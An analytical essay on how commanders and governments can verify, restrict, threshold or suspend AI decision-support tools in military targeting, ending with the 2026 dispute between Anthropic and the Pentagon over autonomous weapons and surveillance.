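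The pace of operations complicates the question of what verification is "feasible". A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to decide and can do little more than read the screen, whereas a headquarters that chooses to strike 1,000 fixed sites on the first day of a planned war has set its own deadline. It would be odd if an attacker could reduce its duty to verify by scheduling more attacks than its staff could examine. However, simultaneous strikes may protect the attacking force by disabling air defences before they can respond. That can justify hasty verification of the air defences, but not of a minor building that could be struck the following week.

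The duty to cancel is also relevant to drift. Once a commander learns that a recognition model confuses wrecks with intact tanks, the model's earlier test results no longer make reliance reasonable, even if the software is still officially approved.

### Britain, the Red Cross and the United Nations

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including both planning assistants and armed drones, with more scrutiny for riskier systems. It covers a system's whole life, from the requirements and data to operation and disposal, and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI.

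This closes the gap left by Directive 3000.09, at least on paper. But JSP 936 leaves much to the judgement of the responsible officers and sets no general limit on errors. It is also an internal policy, so its effect depends on whether those officers are willing to delay a project their own organisation wants. The British approach would probably have brought a system like Lavender under review before use, but it would not by itself have determined how accurate the system had to be.

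The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, but it accepts that decision-support systems could help commanders protect civilians, for instance by combining information about where they are. It holds that these systems must support human judgement and not replace it, and that people must make the legal assessments themselves, with enough time and information to do so. This would rule out an officer's nominal approval of a machine's list.

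Many states at the United Nations have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts in Geneva has discussed for years. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a broader, non-binding resolution on military AI, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life of such systems. Russia voted against it and preferred to keep the subject in the Geneva group. That group's mandate covers weapons, so decision support would have received little attention there.

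The United States led a separate political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states endorsed. It explicitly covers decision-support systems and calls for testing within well-defined uses, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to disengage systems that behave unexpectedly. These commitments resemble the remedies that the experiments support, but the declaration has no inspectors or penalties.

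### When a commander should not rely on the output

A commander applying general principles still has to decide what would justify setting aside a particular output. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups the risks under scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope means the tasks and conditions developers built the system for. The data have to suit the question. Interaction concerns whether users understand the system well enough to avoid over-trusting or ignoring it.

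The easiest restriction to apply is one on using a system outside the conditions it was tested in. An officer can tell that nobody tested the system in snow without knowing its error rate there. Taken literally, however, the rule would prohibit all use in battle, because every battle differs in some way from every test. A workable version lists the changes known to matter, such as a new sensor, season, enemy vehicle or language, and requires a new test when one occurs.

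Even when used within its intended scope, a system can have an unknown error rate. If a unit has tested a summarising tool on only 20 reports and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 14%. That might be acceptable for sorting routine mail, where a clerk will notice most mistakes, but not for summaries that people act on without reading the original reports.

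Some conclusions go beyond what any data could support. Satellite images may show tanks massing at a border, but they cannot directly show whether a leader has decided to invade. Suppose such a build-up precedes 90% of invasions and also accompanies 80% of bluffs, and that an invasion seemed 20% likely beforehand. Perfect recognition of every tank would raise the probability only to 22%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22.

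A better image model would not help, because the presence of tanks is weak evidence of intentions. Similarly, how often a person changes phones is weak evidence of their allegiance. In these cases, a restriction should stay until somebody obtains a different kind of evidence, even if the software improves.

Lack of time to verify is a problem in how people and the system interact. When the deadline comes from incoming missiles, the military has to decide before the battle whether the system is reliable enough to follow. If it comes from a quota or a planning schedule, banning the system without relaxing that quota or schedule might leave the same tired officers making just as many decisions with less information.

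A commander has to weigh the severity of a possible error alongside all three of Georgetown's categories. A detection that is right 60% of the time is a good reason to send a surveillance drone for a second look, since an error would only waste some fuel, but it is a poor reason to bomb a house. An error is more severe when the act can't be undone, so a commander should demand more evidence for a strike than for a blockade that could end the next day. A staff that classifies tools only as approved or unapproved overlooks these differences, since the same tool can be safe for one decision and dangerous for another.

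### Bans, second sources, thresholds and suspension

The strictest restriction is to forbid a use altogether. The Senate committee's text would prohibit AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill, so decision-support software could still help choose nuclear targets.

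A ban can also apply to a product. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the fiscal 2026 defence law bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. Bans are easy to understand and hard to weaken under pressure, but banning one company's model does not address errors that competing models also make.

Requiring a second source allows continued use of the tool but prevents its output from justifying an action alone. Suppose that 60% of a system's target nominations are right, and that an independent source confirms 90% of the real targets and 10% of the false ones. Of the confirmed nominations, 93% will be right. But if the second source repeats the first in half the cases, perhaps because both draw on the same database entry, it will always agree in those cases, and only 72% of confirmed nominations will be right. A two-source rule therefore needs to define independence, and an officer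 needs to be able to trace both sources back to their origin.

Labelling AI-generated text supports this kind of rule. With a label on the ship report, readers would have known that a chatbot's conclusion was not a second opinion from an analyst. But a label alone restricts nothing, and readers may stop noticing labels once most reports carry them. Labelling each model-generated claim would be more useful than putting a notice on the cover.

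A confidence threshold blocks outputs below a set score. The threshold can vary with the stakes, so that redirecting a camera requires a lower score than nominating a target. It works only if testers have recently checked the system's calibration in similar conditions. The people who need more targets should not be able to lower the threshold, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, so another headquarters could control it.

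Suspension deals with problems that appear after approval. A unit might check 20 random outputs a week and suspend the tool if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the unit will suspend the tool unnecessarily in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four times a year. If the error rate rises to 20%, the unit has a 79% chance of suspending it in the first week. A stricter trigger would catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms. Commanders should choose the trigger in advance, because during an offensive they will have strong reasons to explain away errors that would trigger a suspension.

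Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that oversight is needed but that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions promptly as the tools improve. A review date for each restriction would help, provided the restriction stays in force until the review is done. If restrictions expired without review, a shortage of testers would gradually remove them all.

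### Human error, delay and rivals

Opponents of restrictions can point out that human analysts make serious errors too. Analysts misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without AI, and in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment the judges found only 48% of the human plans viable. Returning a task to people does not make it safe. If analysts were wrong about 10% of targets alone and 6% with software, banning the software would cause four more errors in every 100 targets.

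This is a strong argument, but it depends on a comparison that armies seldom make, and it assumes that the number of decisions stays the same. If analysts alone produce 50 targets a month with five errors, and analysts with software produce 500 with 30 errors, the software lowers the error rate from 10% to 6% but multiplies the number of people wrongly attacked. This is an improvement only if the additional 450 targets were worth attacking, which accuracy tests cannot determine.

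The software should also be compared with the whole staff it replaces, not with a single analyst. Clark observes that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while the reasoning behind an AI system's plan is almost impossible to follow. A tool could outperform each specialist and still miss a conflict that the logistics officer and the lawyer would have found by reading the same plan. But a staff whose members all defer to one confident colonel also provides little checking. Only a trial with realistic teams can show which effect is larger.

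Delay can cost lives as well. Suppose a system reports a mobile missile launcher and is right 80% of the time. Count the benefit of destroying a real launcher as 1 and the harm of a mistaken strike as *h*. Striking at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2*h* on average. A second source takes an hour, confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. In that hour a real launcher has a 30% chance of leaving. Waiting is then worth

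0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 × *h* = 0.504 − 0.02*h*.

Waiting is better when *h* is above about 1.6, so the commander should wait if a mistaken strike would do twice as much harm as a correct one does good. For a fixed building, the threshold falls to about 0.4. If the launcher has a 90% chance of leaving, waiting is hardly ever best, and the commander should strike at once if *h* is below 4 and otherwise not strike.

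The argument from delay is valid for targets such as air defence and mobile launchers, but very weak for buildings that planners have kept on a list for years. A general appeal to speed does not account for this difference, and neither does a rule that officers must always wait.

In his strategy, Hegseth also calls military AI a race. Rivals who accept more errors might plan faster, field new models sooner and learn more from using them. A country that spends a year approving each version could have to defend against machine-speed attacks with year-old tools. Experience in Ukraine, where both sides keep adapting, gives this argument some support.

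But a rival's speed does not make one's own system more accurate. An army that acts quickly on a false report may waste its missiles, hit its own troops or start a fight it did not want. The race argument is also too broad if it covers every use. Checking whether a target is a school before a planned campaign gives China little advantage, while restricting the software that guides interceptors could give it a large one. Commanders could exempt urgent defensive uses and keep strict rules for deliberate attacks, without slowing most of the research. The strategy compares the risk of delay with the risk of imperfect alignment, but neither is always greater, so the comparison needs evidence about each use.

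### Anthropic's argument from unreliability

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested whether a supplier can restrict reliance on its own model. Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. It rejected contract changes that, according to Liang, removed safeguards against using the model in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labeling the company a supply-chain risk.

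Anthropic objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds and to fully autonomous weapons because of the risk of error. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in February that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He was not arguing against military AI in general, or against ever using autonomous weapons.

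The Pentagon answered that it did not intend to use Claude in either way and that law and policy already governed such uses. It also said it needed to be able to use its suppliers' models for all lawful purposes. Officials said a private company should not dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

Much of what testers have found about language models supports Anthropic's argument, including confident errors and advice that changes with the wording of a question. But human approval does not remove those errors. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each of a model's recommendations, the result may differ little from autonomy. Anthropic drew its line at the absence of a human decision, which is clear enough to write into a contract. However, the evidence on automation bias suggests that an argument based on reliability should also limit some uses in which a human formally decides,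 which would go further than the two exceptions Anthropic asked for.

The Pentagon has the better case on who should have the final say. A supplier does not see the mission, answers to its owners and could change its terms during a war. If each company set its own limits, a headquarters using five models would work under five sets of rules. Elected governments, unlike companies, also answer to voters for the use of force.

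That argument does not answer the point about reliability, however, because a use can be lawful even if the model performs it badly. Much of the protection the Pentagon invoked was policy, including Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite and which the president told it to rewrite three months later. The law of armed conflict would still apply, but it requires commanders to act reasonably on the information they have, which they cannot do if nobody tells them where the model fails.

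The supplier often knows most about those failures because it has trained the model and seen it used elsewhere. Rules could require it to disclose them without giving it a veto over operations. A bipartisan Senate bill from October moves toward such a requirement. It would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). To be useful to a commander, the reports would have to cover the conditions in which a model loses accuracy and every update that might change those conditions. They would have to reach the units that use the model as well as the office that buys it.
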